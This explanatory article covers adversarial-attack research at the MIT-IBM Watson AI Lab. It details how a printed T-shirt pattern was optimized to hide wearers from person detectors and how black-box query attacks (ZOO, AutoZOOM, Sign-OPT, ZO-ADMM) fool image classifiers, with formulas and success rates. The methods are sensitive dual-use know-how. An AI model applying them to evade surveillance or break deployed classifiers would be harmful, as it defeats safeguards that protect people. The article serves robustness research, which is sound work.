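# Adversarial Attack Research at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab: The Adversarial T-shirt and Query-Efficient Attacks

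## The lab and the kinds of attack it studied

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab was a research laboratory that IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran on MIT's campus from 2017 to 2026. A small part of its work concerned adversarial attacks, which are deliberate alterations to an input, usually an image, that cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. The best-known result is a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from one person detector in 57% of test video frames and from another in 47%. The same researchers and their university partners also attacked models whose inner workings the attacker cannot inspect, and much of that work aimed to reduce the number of trial inputs such an attack needs.

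### The lab and its people

IBM and MIT announced the lab on 7 September 2017, with IBM committing the funds. It supported over 210 research projects, which led to over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles, according to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* page. In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, David Cox, who directed the lab for IBM, credited its success mainly to having IBM researchers on campus. On 29 April 2026 the partners launched a successor, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, as Sazinsky reported in *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026). The new lab covers quantum computing as well as artificial intelligence.

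Pin-Yu Chen's name appears most often on the attack papers. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Pin-Yu Chen* profile, he works at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, and is a principal investigator on lab projects. Sijia Liu was on the lab's research staff from 2018 to 2020 and has been an affiliated professor there since 2021, according to the *Sijia Liu* page at Michigan State University, now his main employer. Two more lab researchers, Quanfu Fan and Gaoyuan Zhang, worked on the T-shirt. Fan's other publications are mostly about image and video recognition.

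A team at Northeastern University in Boston also worked on the T-shirt. Xue Lin, whom some press reports call Shelley Lin, was an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering there, and Kaidi Xu was a doctoral student in her group.

How far this work counts as lab research depends on the affiliations listed on each paper, which vary. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed how to attack a model through its outputs alone. It lists the Watson research center and the University of California, Davis, as affiliations, and dates from August 2017, some weeks before the lab existed. A later interview with Chen, TechTalks' *Robust AI*, still credited the work to the lab. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), which presented a method that needs far fewer trial inputs than ZOO, lists the lab as the affiliation of Chen and Liu, while Tu and Ting were at the University of Michigan.

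*Sign-OPT* (2019), by Cheng, Singh and colleagues, describes an attack that needs only the model's final decision. The paper lists Chen and Liu under "IBM Research" and its first author under the University of California, Los Angeles, but the lab's website presents Sign-OPT as the lab's own work. The absence of the lab's name from the paper may mean little, since the conference listing for AutoZOOM also shortens the name to "IBM Research".

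*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) has the most even split of authors, with four at Northeastern, four at the lab and one at MIT. Xu, the first author, was at Northeastern. The attack research is therefore better understood as the work of a network around Chen and Liu that was based partly at the lab than as the work of a single institution.

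### What an adversarial example is

An image classifier takes a picture and gives each possible class, such as "cat" or "dog", a score. Its answer is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model misclassifies it. The alteration is called the perturbation and is written δ, so if x is the original picture, the altered one is x + δ.

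Finding a good δ is an optimization problem. In the overview by Chen and Liu (2022), *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, one standard form is:

minimize ‖δ‖ + λ · g(x + δ)

The term ‖δ‖ is the distortion, a measure of how much the picture has changed. The term g is the attack loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to succeeding. The weight λ sets how much success matters relative to keeping the change small.

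A common choice for g is the margin by which the correct class leads. If a classifier gives a photograph of a cat 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", the runner-up, the margin is 0.50. As the attacker adjusts δ, the margin shrinks. g reaches zero when the two scores are equal and stays there if "dog" pulls ahead, so only the distortion is left to reduce. (In practice the attacker can require a small lead for "dog" to avoid a tie.) If λ is too small, leaving the picture unchanged gives the lowest total loss, and if λ is too large, the attack works but changes the picture more than necessary. One well-known algorithm, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, therefore searches for the smallest λ at which the attack still succeeds.

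The cat example is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, and its loss measures how far that class's score is below the highest score.

There are several ways to measure distortion, and two of them recur in this research. The L2 distortion is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. The L-infinity distortion is the largest change in any single pixel. Take a picture of just four grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and compare two perturbations:

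- (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) has an L2 distortion of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and an L-infinity distortion of 0.4.
- (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has an L2 distortion of √(4 × 0.0625) = 0.5 and an L-infinity distortion of 0.25.

By L2 the two are equally large. By L-infinity the evenly spread change is the smaller.

The gap between the two measures widens at realistic image sizes. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of one classifier that ZOO attacked, has 268,203 numbers. Adding 0.01 to each would be hard for a person to notice and gives an L-infinity distortion of only 0.01, but an L2 distortion of about 5.2. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a distortion of 1 on both measures. Neither measure reliably predicts what a person would notice, and Chen and colleagues called the best measure of similarity an open question. A claim that one attack produces "smaller" perturbations than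 another is clear only if it specifies the measure.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. The attacks here all target models that have already been trained. Tampering with the training data is a separate field, which Chen and Liu's overview also covers. The attacks here differ mainly in how much access the attacker has to the model, and less access makes an attack harder.

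In a white-box attack, the attacker has the most access, including the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The attacker can then run backpropagation, the same procedure that trains neural networks, to compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the attack loss. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, then repeats the process. The T-shirt was a white-box attack because its designers optimized the pattern by backpropagation through the detectors they meant to fool.

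In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the model's outputs. Sending one input and receiving the answer counts as one query. Commercial image-recognition services work this way. A customer uploads a picture and gets labels back, while the provider keeps the network private. Chen told TechTalks that developers had once expected this secrecy to protect their models. ZOO was strong evidence that it didn't, because it matched a leading white-box attack using only the model's output scores.

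The difficulty of a black-box attack depends on what the model returns for each query. In the soft-label setting, it returns a score for every class. If a small change to the cat picture moves "cat" from 0.70 to 0.69, the attacker learns that the change helped, and can estimate the gradient from enough such trials. In the hard-label setting, the model returns only its final decision. The answer stays "cat" after the same small change, so the attacker learns nothing until a change flips the decision. Chen and Liu describe the final decision as the least a model can return and still be useful. Cheng and colleagues regarded the hard-label setting as the most practical one for testing a system with limited access.

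An attacker who cannot query the target at all can still build an adversarial example against a different model and hope that it also fools the target, an approach called transfer. It works because separately trained networks often share weaknesses. But Tu and colleagues pointed out that poor transfer can severely weaken such attacks, and they gave this as a reason to prefer querying the target directly.

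### Cameras and detectors

Besides access to the model, an attacker needs a way to get the perturbation into the input. A digital attack edits the image file, so the attacker controls the exact value of every pixel the model receives. The query-based methods are digital attacks. In a physical attack, the perturbation is a real object in front of a camera, so what the model receives also depends on the printer, the lighting, the distance, the viewing angle and the camera.

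Before the T-shirt, researchers had made physical attacks work with stickers on a stop sign, patterns printed on eyeglass frames, and a patterned piece of cardboard that fooled a person detector. Xu and colleagues noted that these objects were rigid and mostly stationary, whereas a shirt wrinkles and stretches as its wearer moves.

Physical attacks also change what counts as a small perturbation. A pattern on a shirt can be as bold as the designer likes, because people are used to patterned clothing. Whether the pattern is faint matters far less than whether it still works after being printed and filmed.

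The T-shirt also differs from the query-based attacks in its target. Those attacks targeted classifiers, which give one answer for a whole picture. The T-shirt targeted person detectors, which have to locate people as well as recognise them. A detector draws a box around each person and gives the box a confidence score. The two detectors in the T-shirt experiments, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, were both trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs with 80 classes of object, including "person".

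A detector scores many candidate boxes of different positions, sizes and shapes, discards those that score below a threshold, and reports the rest. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7. If three overlapping candidates around one man score 0.91, 0.84 and 0.72, an attack that lowers only the best of them to 0.65 fails, because the other two still clear the threshold and the man still gets a box. Wu and colleagues, who designed another adversarial garment, made the same point in a passage that *This Real-Life "Invisibility Cloak" Hides You From Person-Detecting Machine Learning Models* quotes, saying that an attack on a detector must fool thousands of candidates, while a classifier has a single output. Against YOLOv2, Xu and colleagues therefore used the highest score of any "person" box as their attack loss, since once that score is below the threshold, all the others are too.

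Whoever installs the detector chooses the threshold. A man whose best box scored 0.65 would be missed at a threshold of 0.7 but detected at 0.5. A lower threshold also produces more boxes around things that are not people. According to a supplement to the T-shirt paper, operators of real systems have to settle this trade-off by experiment. An attack success rate therefore holds for a particular detector at a particular threshold. For the T-shirt, this rate is the share of test video frames in which the attack worked.

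### Why the researchers built attacks

Chen gave his reasons for studying attacks in the 2019 interview with TechTalks. Accuracy on a standard set of test pictures is an average, and a high average can hide serious failures. A classifier that labels 99 out of 100 photographs correctly may still mislabel slightly altered copies of all 99. "Robustness is about worst-case scenario performance," he said, giving the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise a stop sign even when somebody has tampered with it. Researchers can use attacks to look for the worst case before a model goes into service, much as security firms break into a client's network to find its weak points.

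Lin described the T-shirt similarly in Northeastern University's *This T-shirt could make you invisible to deep neural networks*. She said the ultimate goal was to design secure systems, "but the first step is to benchmark their vulnerabilities." She also told *The Boston Globe* she hoped to fix the problem, according to Commercial Integrator's *New T-Shirt Design Aimed at Confusing, Improving AI-Based Video Surveillance Systems* (2019).

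A successful attack proves that a model can fail, but an unsuccessful one may mean either that the model is robust or only that the attack was weak. Tu and colleagues used this to justify their interest in efficiency, because a model looks safer than it is when an attack wastes queries and the tester runs out. The group also looked for ways to prove robustness. CNN-Cert, a method that Chen presented in the same interview, calculates a perturbation size for a given picture below which the model's answer provably cannot change. No attack can provide this guarantee, but CNN-Cert requires full access to the network and a new calculation for every picture.

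The defensive purpose is credible, but the researchers also foresaw other uses. Chen acknowledged that people with malicious aims might find AutoZOOM useful, and its code was public. In its web article on Sign-OPT, the lab called efficiency a double-edged sword, since an attacker can run a more efficient attack more often, and urged developers to build safeguards against it. The T-shirt paper gives the security of surveillance systems as a motive and, in the same passage, offers its results as insights for designing further adversarial clothing.

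## The adversarial T-shirt

A shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves, so a pattern that works on flat cloth may fail when worn. Xu and colleagues filmed how a shirt moves and designed the pattern to account for those movements.

### The cardboard patch

The closest forerunner of the shirt was a square of printed cardboard, about 40 cm on each side, that a person holds in front of the body to hide from the YOLOv2 detector. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé made it at KU Leuven in Belgium and described their method in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the patch onto the middle of each person it found, and used backpropagation to change the patch until the detector's scores fell. Throughout this process, they rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, resized it, and varied its brightness, contrast and noise.

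YOLOv2 gives each box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and a score for each class. The patch that lowered the objectness score worked best. With it pasted into the test photographs, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 78% for a patch that lowered only the "person" score and 87% for a patch of random noise.

The printed patch also worked on camera, but the person had to hold it in the right place, and Thys and colleagues did not report a success rate for it. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. They expected that a good simulation of clothing would make a T-shirt version possible. Xu and colleagues posted the first version of their shirt paper six months later.

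### Expectation over Transformation

The random rotations and brightness changes follow an idea called Expectation over Transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it after others had found that adversarial pictures often stopped working when the viewing angle changed slightly. An ordinary attack looks for the δ that minimizes the attack loss g(x + δ) for one fixed picture. Expectation over Transformation instead minimizes an average:

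minimize the average of g(t(x + δ)) over random transformations t

Here t is any transformation the picture undergoes between the designer's file and the model, such as a rotation, a change of light or camera noise. The designer chooses the range of transformations in advance. Computing the average over all of them is impossible, so each step of the optimization draws a few at random, computes the gradient through them, and adjusts the pattern slightly.

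Suppose one pattern lowers a detector's score for its wearer to 0.1 when he faces the camera but leaves it at 0.9 when he turns 15 degrees. Another pattern gives 0.4 in both positions. An attack optimized only for the front view selects the first pattern. Expectation over Transformation uses the average score, which is 0.5 for the first pattern and 0.4 for the second, so it selects the second. That pattern keeps the wearer's score below a threshold of 0.7 in both positions.

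Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier would classify it as a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong class and 2 as a turtle. The transformations could change the turtle's orientation, lighting and distance, but they did not have to bend it because it was rigid.

### Measuring how a shirt moves

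Xu and colleagues needed a set of transformations that included wrinkles, so they printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people moving in it. Camera calibration software then located the points where the squares meet, usually all 128 in an 8-by-16 grid. These served as control points, because the change in their positions between two frames shows how the cloth has moved.

The software sometimes missed a point, so the researchers could not pair the points in order. They marked four corners of the shirt region by hand and used them to line up the perspective of the two frames. Then they paired each point with its nearest neighbour in the other frame and dropped any pair whose points were too far apart.

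This gives the movement of 128 points, but the pattern has many more pixels. A thin plate spline fills in the rest. It is a smooth formula for displacement whose name comes from the way a thin metal sheet bends when pins hold it in place at a few points. For a pixel p at horizontal position h and vertical position v, the displacement in one direction is:

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁h + a₂v + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), where U(r) = r² log r

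The first three terms move the pattern as a flat sheet. If a₀ is 5 and the other coefficients are zero, every pixel shifts by 5. If a₁ is 0.1 and the others are zero, a pixel at h = 100 shifts by 10 and a pixel at h = 200 shifts by 20, so the sheet stretches. Together with the matching terms for the other direction, these terms can also rotate and slant the sheet. The sum bends the sheet by adding a contribution from each control point i that depends on the point's distance rᵢ from the pixel. The coefficient cᵢ sets the strength and direction of that contribution.

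Xu and colleagues find the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations. With 128 control points, the horizontal and vertical displacements each have 131 unknowns. For each, one equation per control point makes the formula reproduce the movement seen in the video, and three more keep the bending terms from duplicating the flat ones. Xu and colleagues could apply wrinkles measured from real cloth to any pattern they wanted to test, without the clothing simulation that Thys and colleagues had expected a shirt to require.

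### Colour, smoothness and the attack loss

Printers and cameras also change colours. Thys and colleagues had penalized colours far from a list of printable ones, while Xu and colleagues predicted the change. They printed a palette on a shirt, photographed it with a phone, and used 960 pairs of original and photographed colours to fit a quadratic formula that estimates how any colour on the screen will look on the cloth.

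The optimization combined all this in a simulated version of each training frame:

1. Add slight random noise to the pattern.
2. Bend it with one of the measured splines.
3. Convert its colours to the predicted printed colours.
4. Paste it over the shirt in the video frame.
5. Resize and blur the part of the frame that contains the wearer, vary its contrast and brightness, and adjust the brightness of the whole frame.

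The detector then scored the result, and backpropagation through every step gave the gradient for the pattern. The same pattern had to work on all the frames.

The attack loss is the highest "person" score among the boxes that overlap the wearer. If two boxes around the wearer score 0.88 and 0.74 and a box around a companion scores 0.95, the loss is 0.88. Without the overlap condition, the optimization would target the companion, whom the shirt is not meant to hide. The loss also has a floor, described in the supplement to *Adversarial T-shirt!* by Xu and colleagues, so lowering scores that are already low enough does not reduce it further.

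Because the print can be bold, the objective has no distortion term. Instead, it penalises total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, with a weight λ. A higher λ forces smoother transitions and allows less fine detail. At λ = 1 the pattern evaded YOLOv2 in 82% of digital test frames but only 51% of physical ones, probably because a camera does not capture such fine detail well. At λ = 3 the rates were 74% and 57%, and at λ = 5 they were 69% and 55%. Xu and colleagues chose 3, apparently based on the physical test results. This would inflate the 57% a little, though the result at λ = 5 suggests that the effect is small.

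### One pattern for two detectors

The method so far produces a pattern for one detector. If the same shirt has to fool both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, minimizing the average of their losses can produce a pattern that works well on the easier detector but poorly on the harder one. The T-shirt team instead adopted a method for attacking several models at once from *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which Liu and Chen of the lab co-wrote.

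The alternative gives each detector a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The optimization chooses the pattern that makes the weighted loss as small as possible, while the weights shift to make it as large as possible:

minimize over δ, maximize over w: Σ wᵢLᵢ(δ) − (γ/2)‖w − 1/N‖² + λ · TV(δ)

Lᵢ is the average loss for detector i, N is the number of detectors, and TV is the total variation. Without the middle term, all the weight would go to whichever detector currently has the highest loss. Wang and colleagues warned that this makes the optimization unstable and the result less general. The middle term therefore penalizes weights that are far from equal, and γ sets the size of the penalty.

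Suppose the losses are 0.9 for Faster R-CNN and 0.3 for YOLOv2. The weight on Faster R-CNN is then 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.3)/(2γ), up to a maximum of 1. At γ = 1, the value that Xu and colleagues used, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the next change to the pattern mainly helps against Faster R-CNN. Lowering γ makes the weights more unequal until they reach 1 and 0 at γ = 0.6. Raising γ moves both weights towards 0.5, which is plain averaging. The optimization alternates between small changes to the pattern and to the weights, so the balance shifts as one detector becomes easier to fool.

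### The experiments

Xu and colleagues filmed people in the checkerboard shirt in an office, an elevator, a hallway and two streets, in clips of 5 to 10 seconds. The paper's main text lists 40 training videos with 2,003 frames, but the appendix table lists 30 training videos with 1,469 frames and 10 test videos with 534. The table is probably right, because its figures add up to the totals in the main text, which also mentions 10 digital test videos.

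In the digital tests, software pasted the pattern onto the shirts in those 10 videos. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but still found the person in ordinary clothes, which excluded general detector failures. For the physical tests, the researchers printed the patterns on white T-shirts and filmed 24 new videos (928 frames) of two or three people walking, one of them in the adversarial shirt. Some videos included people and places not in the training footage. At the threshold of 0.7, both detectors found over 97% of people in normal clothing.

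The researchers compared their shirt with two others. For the first, they used the same method without the spline, so the pattern accounted for rotation, scale and light but not for wrinkles. For the second, they made the pattern with Thys and colleagues' code. The rates below are for patterns that target a single detector.

| Shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
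|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the spline | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |
| Without the spline | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues, retrained | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |

The comparison with the second row is more informative because only the spline differs. The spline added about 20 percentage points in the physical tests against each detector, which is good evidence that modelling the cloth mattered.

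The patch in the last row was designed for stiff cardboard, though Xu and colleagues retrained it on their own videos and matched its size to their pattern. The 18% therefore measures how well that design works on a moving shirt, and is weak evidence of how well the original attack works. Results depend heavily on test conditions. Thys and colleagues' own patch hid about three quarters of the people in their test photographs at a threshold of 0.4, which is harder for an attacker than 0.7.

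In digital tests, a pattern optimized for the average loss succeeded in 60% of frames against YOLOv2 and 32% against Faster R-CNN, the harder detector to fool. The min-max method raised the Faster R-CNN rate to 47%, as intended, but lowered the YOLOv2 rate to 53%. A shirt designed to fool both detectors was still clearly less effective against each than a shirt made for that detector alone. Xu and colleagues reported this comparison only for digital tests.

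### Where the shirt failed

Without such joint optimization, a pattern made for one detector fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of digital frames, and the spline made no difference. The shirt without the spline scored 11% and 13%, and the retrained patch scored 10% against both detectors. Modelling cloth better evidently helps a pattern reach the camera intact, but does not make it exploit a weakness the two detectors share.

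The wearer's position also mattered. Xu and colleagues filmed five more people, who had not appeared in the earlier videos, and tested the shirt against YOLOv2. It worked well up to an angle of about 20 degrees and a distance of 4 metres. At 30 degrees the success rate dropped sharply because part of the pattern was out of sight, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly.

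Posture had a large effect even with the camera 1 to 2 metres away and directly facing the wearer. The shirt succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place, 53% when crouching and 32% when sitting. The spline helped most with crouching and least with sitting, where the success rates without it were 27% and 26%. It may have helped less with sitting because a spline can bend a pattern but cannot hide part of it, as a deep fold or an arm does. When the wearer covered much of the pattern with a hand, the attack could fail with or without the spline, and the researchers left occlusion as an open problem.

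In the main physical tests, the shirt's success rate against YOLOv2 was 64% indoors and 47% outdoors. Xu and colleagues attributed the gap to changes in light and other surroundings. The rate was 59% in the unfamiliar location, so the pattern had not simply adapted to the places in the training videos. Crowds and clutter seemed to reduce success less. In separate tests, the shirt succeeded in 73% of frames in a busy office, 65% in a parking lot and 54% at a crossroads. The spline added only 4 percentage points in the office and 3 at the crossroads, much less than its average benefit.

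### The figures in the press

Many descriptions of the shirt give higher success rates, which come from the first version of the paper, the preprint *Evading Real-Time Person Detectors by Adversarial T-shirt* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). The preprint reported 79% in digital tests and 63% in physical tests against YOLOv2. VentureBeat repeated both numbers, Northeastern University wrote of "more than 60 percent", and Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems blind spots* gave a range of 52% to 63%. The 52% was the preprint's result for Faster R-CNN.

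The published paper replaced these with 74% and 57% for YOLOv2, and 47% for Faster R-CNN in physical tests. It used 24 physical test videos, up from 10 in the preprint, and the researchers had since added the colour formula and a smoother treatment of noise. They had also raised the threshold for Faster R-CNN from 0.6 to 0.7, which should have made that detector easier to evade, yet the success rate against it still fell. The later figures are better to cite because they are based on more footage.

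### Logos on three-dimensional bodies

Liu and another lab researcher, Shiyu Chang, also worked on a design that treats the wearer as a three-dimensional object. In *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) wrapped a letter-shaped logo around computer models of people, placed the models in front of real photographs, and optimized the logo through the rendering software. Across 21 viewing angles, from 10 degrees on one side to 10 on the other, an "H" hid the figures from YOLOv2 in 88% of images and from its successor, YOLOv3, in 74%. The rates for a "G" were 67% and 41%.

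All of these people were computer models, and the researchers left printing for later work. The attack failed when the figure turned 50 degrees, and its success rate was 40% on a body model not used in training. Hu (2022) pointed to this drop in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* and added that 3D rendering has trouble reproducing how real clothes deform. A logo optimized against YOLOv2 also hid figures from Faster R-CNN in 46% of images, far above the T-shirt's transfer rate. That number is hard to interpret because the logo paper does not report how often Faster R-CNN missed the same figures without a logo.

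## Attacks that work by querying a hidden model

The T-shirt's designers could compute gradients exactly, but an attacker without the model's weights has to estimate them from the model's outputs. This approach, called zeroth-order optimization, minimizes a function using only its values. ZOO, the group's first attack of this kind, could take millions of queries to alter one image.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

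ZOO changes one pixel value at a time and observes how the model's scores respond. For pixel value i, the estimated slope is:

gᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the quantity the attack minimizes, the distortion plus the weighted attack loss. The term h·eᵢ changes only value i of the picture, by h. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. If f is 0.49998 after the attacker raises the value by h and 0.50002 after the attacker lowers it by h, the slope is −0.2, so raising the value helps the attack.

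Estimating each slope takes two queries. A 299-by-299 colour picture has 268,203 values, so one full gradient estimate takes 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query that is about three hours, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of such steps. ZOO therefore picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts those values and repeats.

For large pictures, ZOO also begins with a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and scales it up to full size. If progress stalls, it switches to a finer grid and concentrates on the regions that have changed most, which are usually near the main object. The attack loss uses the logarithms of the scores because a well-trained classifier often gives one class nearly the whole score. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 in the target class's score is tiny, but it increases the logarithm as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 would.

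AutoZOOM changes all the values at once, in a random direction u of length 1:

g = b · [f(x + βu) − f(x)] / β · u

Here β is a small step and b is a scaling factor. The formula measures the slope along u and multiplies u by that slope. This takes two queries, regardless of the picture's size.

For example, a picture with only two values might have a true gradient of (3, 4), with b = 1. The direction (1, 0) has a slope of 3, so the estimate is (3, 0), which gets the first value right and misses the second. The direction (−0.6, −0.8) has a slope of −5, and multiplying the direction by that slope gives exactly (3, 4). The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the gradient, so its slope is zero and the two queries are wasted. For a small enough β, the estimate never points the wrong way, because a negative slope reverses the direction u.

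In a picture with hundreds of thousands of values, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so an estimate from a single direction is poor. Averaging over q directions improves the estimate but takes q + 1 queries. Tu and colleagues used one direction per step until the attack first succeeded, then averaged over several to make the perturbation smaller. They found little benefit beyond four directions.

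AutoZOOM also reduces the number of values to search. In theory, the number of steps this kind of optimization needs grows in proportion to the number of values. For ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, AutoZOOM searches about 3,000 values, 1.15% of the full number, and expands the result to cover the picture. It does this with either ordinary image resizing or the second half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures and then reconstruct them. Training the autoencoder requires other pictures but no queries to the target.

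### How much AutoZOOM saved

Tu and colleagues attacked 50 ImageNet pictures, aiming each time for a randomly chosen wrong class. The target network was Inception-v3.

| Method | Success rate | Mean queries to first success | Mean L2 distortion per pixel at first success (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO with resizing | 76% | 2,226,405 | 4.25 |
| ZOO with autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 17.2 |
| AutoZOOM with resizing | 100% | 14,229 | 12.6 |
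| AutoZOOM with autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 13.6 |

The two methods with resizing searched the same small space, so the difference between them comes mainly from the random directions. The small space was also necessary, since AutoZOOM did not succeed within 200,000 queries when it searched at full resolution. The autoencoder, which gives AutoZOOM its name, saved only another 5% over resizing. Tu and colleagues recommended resizing for robustness tests because it needs no training.

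AutoZOOM's first successful pictures had about three times the distortion of ZOO's. When Tu and colleagues counted the queries each method needed to get below the same distortion limit, AutoZOOM still needed over 99% fewer. But that limit was nearly five times ZOO's average distortion, so the comparison does not show how many queries AutoZOOM would need to match ZOO's picture quality.

Tu and colleagues slightly overstated the query savings on two sets of smaller images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). They reported savings of up to 98.6% and 99.0%, but calculated every percentage against ZOO with a starting λ of 0.1, its slowest setting. When both methods started with a λ of 10, mean queries fell from 13,325 to 510 on MNIST and from 10,015 to 259 on CIFAR-10. Those are savings of 96% and 97%, so the main claim holds.

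*Efficient adversarial robustness evaluation of AI models with limited access* (Chen and Liu, 2019) gives the example of a bagel picture that AutoZOOM altered until the classifier labelled it a grand piano. ZOO needed more than a million queries to do the same.

### When the model returns only its decision

ZOO and AutoZOOM both need scores. In the hard-label setting, the slope they estimate is usually zero. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) minimize a different quantity in the Opt attack, which they introduced in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack*, a paper Chen co-wrote.

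Imagine moving away from the original picture x in a fixed direction θ, which means adding more and more of one pattern. At some distance the model's answer changes. That point is on the decision boundary, the border between the pictures the model labels correctly and those it gets wrong. The attack searches for the direction with the nearest boundary:

minimize over θ: r(θ), the smallest distance r at which the model misclassifies x + r·θ/‖θ‖

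Zeroth-order optimization works on r(θ), the distance to the boundary in direction θ, because it usually changes gradually as the direction turns, while the label changes abruptly. The attacker measures r(θ) by binary search. If the model is right at distance 3 and wrong at distance 4, the attacker queries it at 3.5 to find which half of the interval contains the boundary. Ten such queries narrow the interval to about 0.001.

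Each step of the Opt attack estimates the slope of r from 20 random changes of direction. Each change requires a new binary search, so one step can take hundreds of queries. The method also works on models that have no useful gradient even for someone with full access. Cheng and colleagues used it to fool classifiers built from decision trees within 30,000 queries.

Sign-OPT replaces most of those binary searches with single queries. Suppose the boundary is 3.0 away in the current direction. The attacker tilts the direction slightly at random, goes 3.0 in the new direction, and queries the model with the picture at that point. If the model misclassifies it, the picture is already past the boundary, so the boundary is nearer in the new direction and the tilt was an improvement. Otherwise, the boundary is farther away, and the attacker should tilt the other way.

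The query reveals whether a tilt helps but not by how much. Cheng and colleagues combined 200 of these answers into each estimate:

ĝ = (1/200) · Σ sᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is a random tilt, and sᵢ is +1 if the boundary is farther away and −1 if it is nearer. The attack moves θ opposite to ĝ, measures the new distance by binary search, and repeats.

They tested the attack on ImageNet pictures and the ResNet-50 network, counting any wrong label as a success if the L2 distortion was below 3.0. A distortion of 3.0 spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the usual input size for this network, would change each color value by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Boundary attack in the table is an older method that moves randomly along the decision boundary.

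| Queries | Sign-OPT | Opt attack | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 50% | 14% | 17% |
| 160,000 | 90% | 34% | 42% |

Cheng and colleagues summarized the improvement as five to ten times fewer queries than earlier methods. That summary is fair for large numbers of queries, but at 4,000 queries another method, Guessing Smart, was ahead on ImageNet, where it succeeded on 12% of the pictures, and slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet success rate was still 12% after 160,000 queries.

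*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, appeared the same year as Sign-OPT and also uses single yes-or-no answers near the boundary. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues reported that the two attacks used similar numbers of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation. They reported no comparison on ImageNet. Sign-OPT's large gain over the Opt attack is well supported, but it was not clearly better than the best competing attack of its time.

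### ZO-ADMM and SignHunter

Most query attacks work with one measure of distortion and one kind of feedback. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents a framework, ZO-ADMM, that handles several of each. The team included Xu and Lin from the T-shirt project. ZO-ADMM keeps two copies of the perturbation. It adjusts one to reduce the distortion, which takes no queries, and the other to fool the model, which requires queries. A penalty pulls the copies together until they agree. Switching to another measure of distortion changes only the part that needs no queries. When the model returns only a label, ZO-ADMM averages the results for several randomly altered versions of the picture, which gives it a score that changes gradually instead of a label that changes abruptly.

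On MNIST, ZO-ADMM needed an average of 494 queries with access to the model's scores, while ZOO needed 12,161. A variant called BO-ADMM fits a statistical model to the earlier answers and uses it to choose each new query. It needed only 52 queries, but it succeeded less often (87% against 98%) and produced about four times the L2 distortion. Its average distortion of 7.7 is equivalent to changing every pixel of a digit by more than a quarter of the full brightness range.

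Because Zhao and colleagues used the same method throughout, their ImageNet results also show how much the attacker's goal and the model's feedback matter:

| What the model returns | Mean queries for any wrong label | Mean queries for one chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every class | 891 | 16,058 |
| Only its decision | 11,742 | about 1,520,000 |

The second row lists the queries needed to reach the distortion that ZOO had at its first success, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Still, the hardest case takes roughly 1,700 times as many queries as the easiest. A claim that an attack is "query-efficient" therefore means little unless it specifies both conditions.

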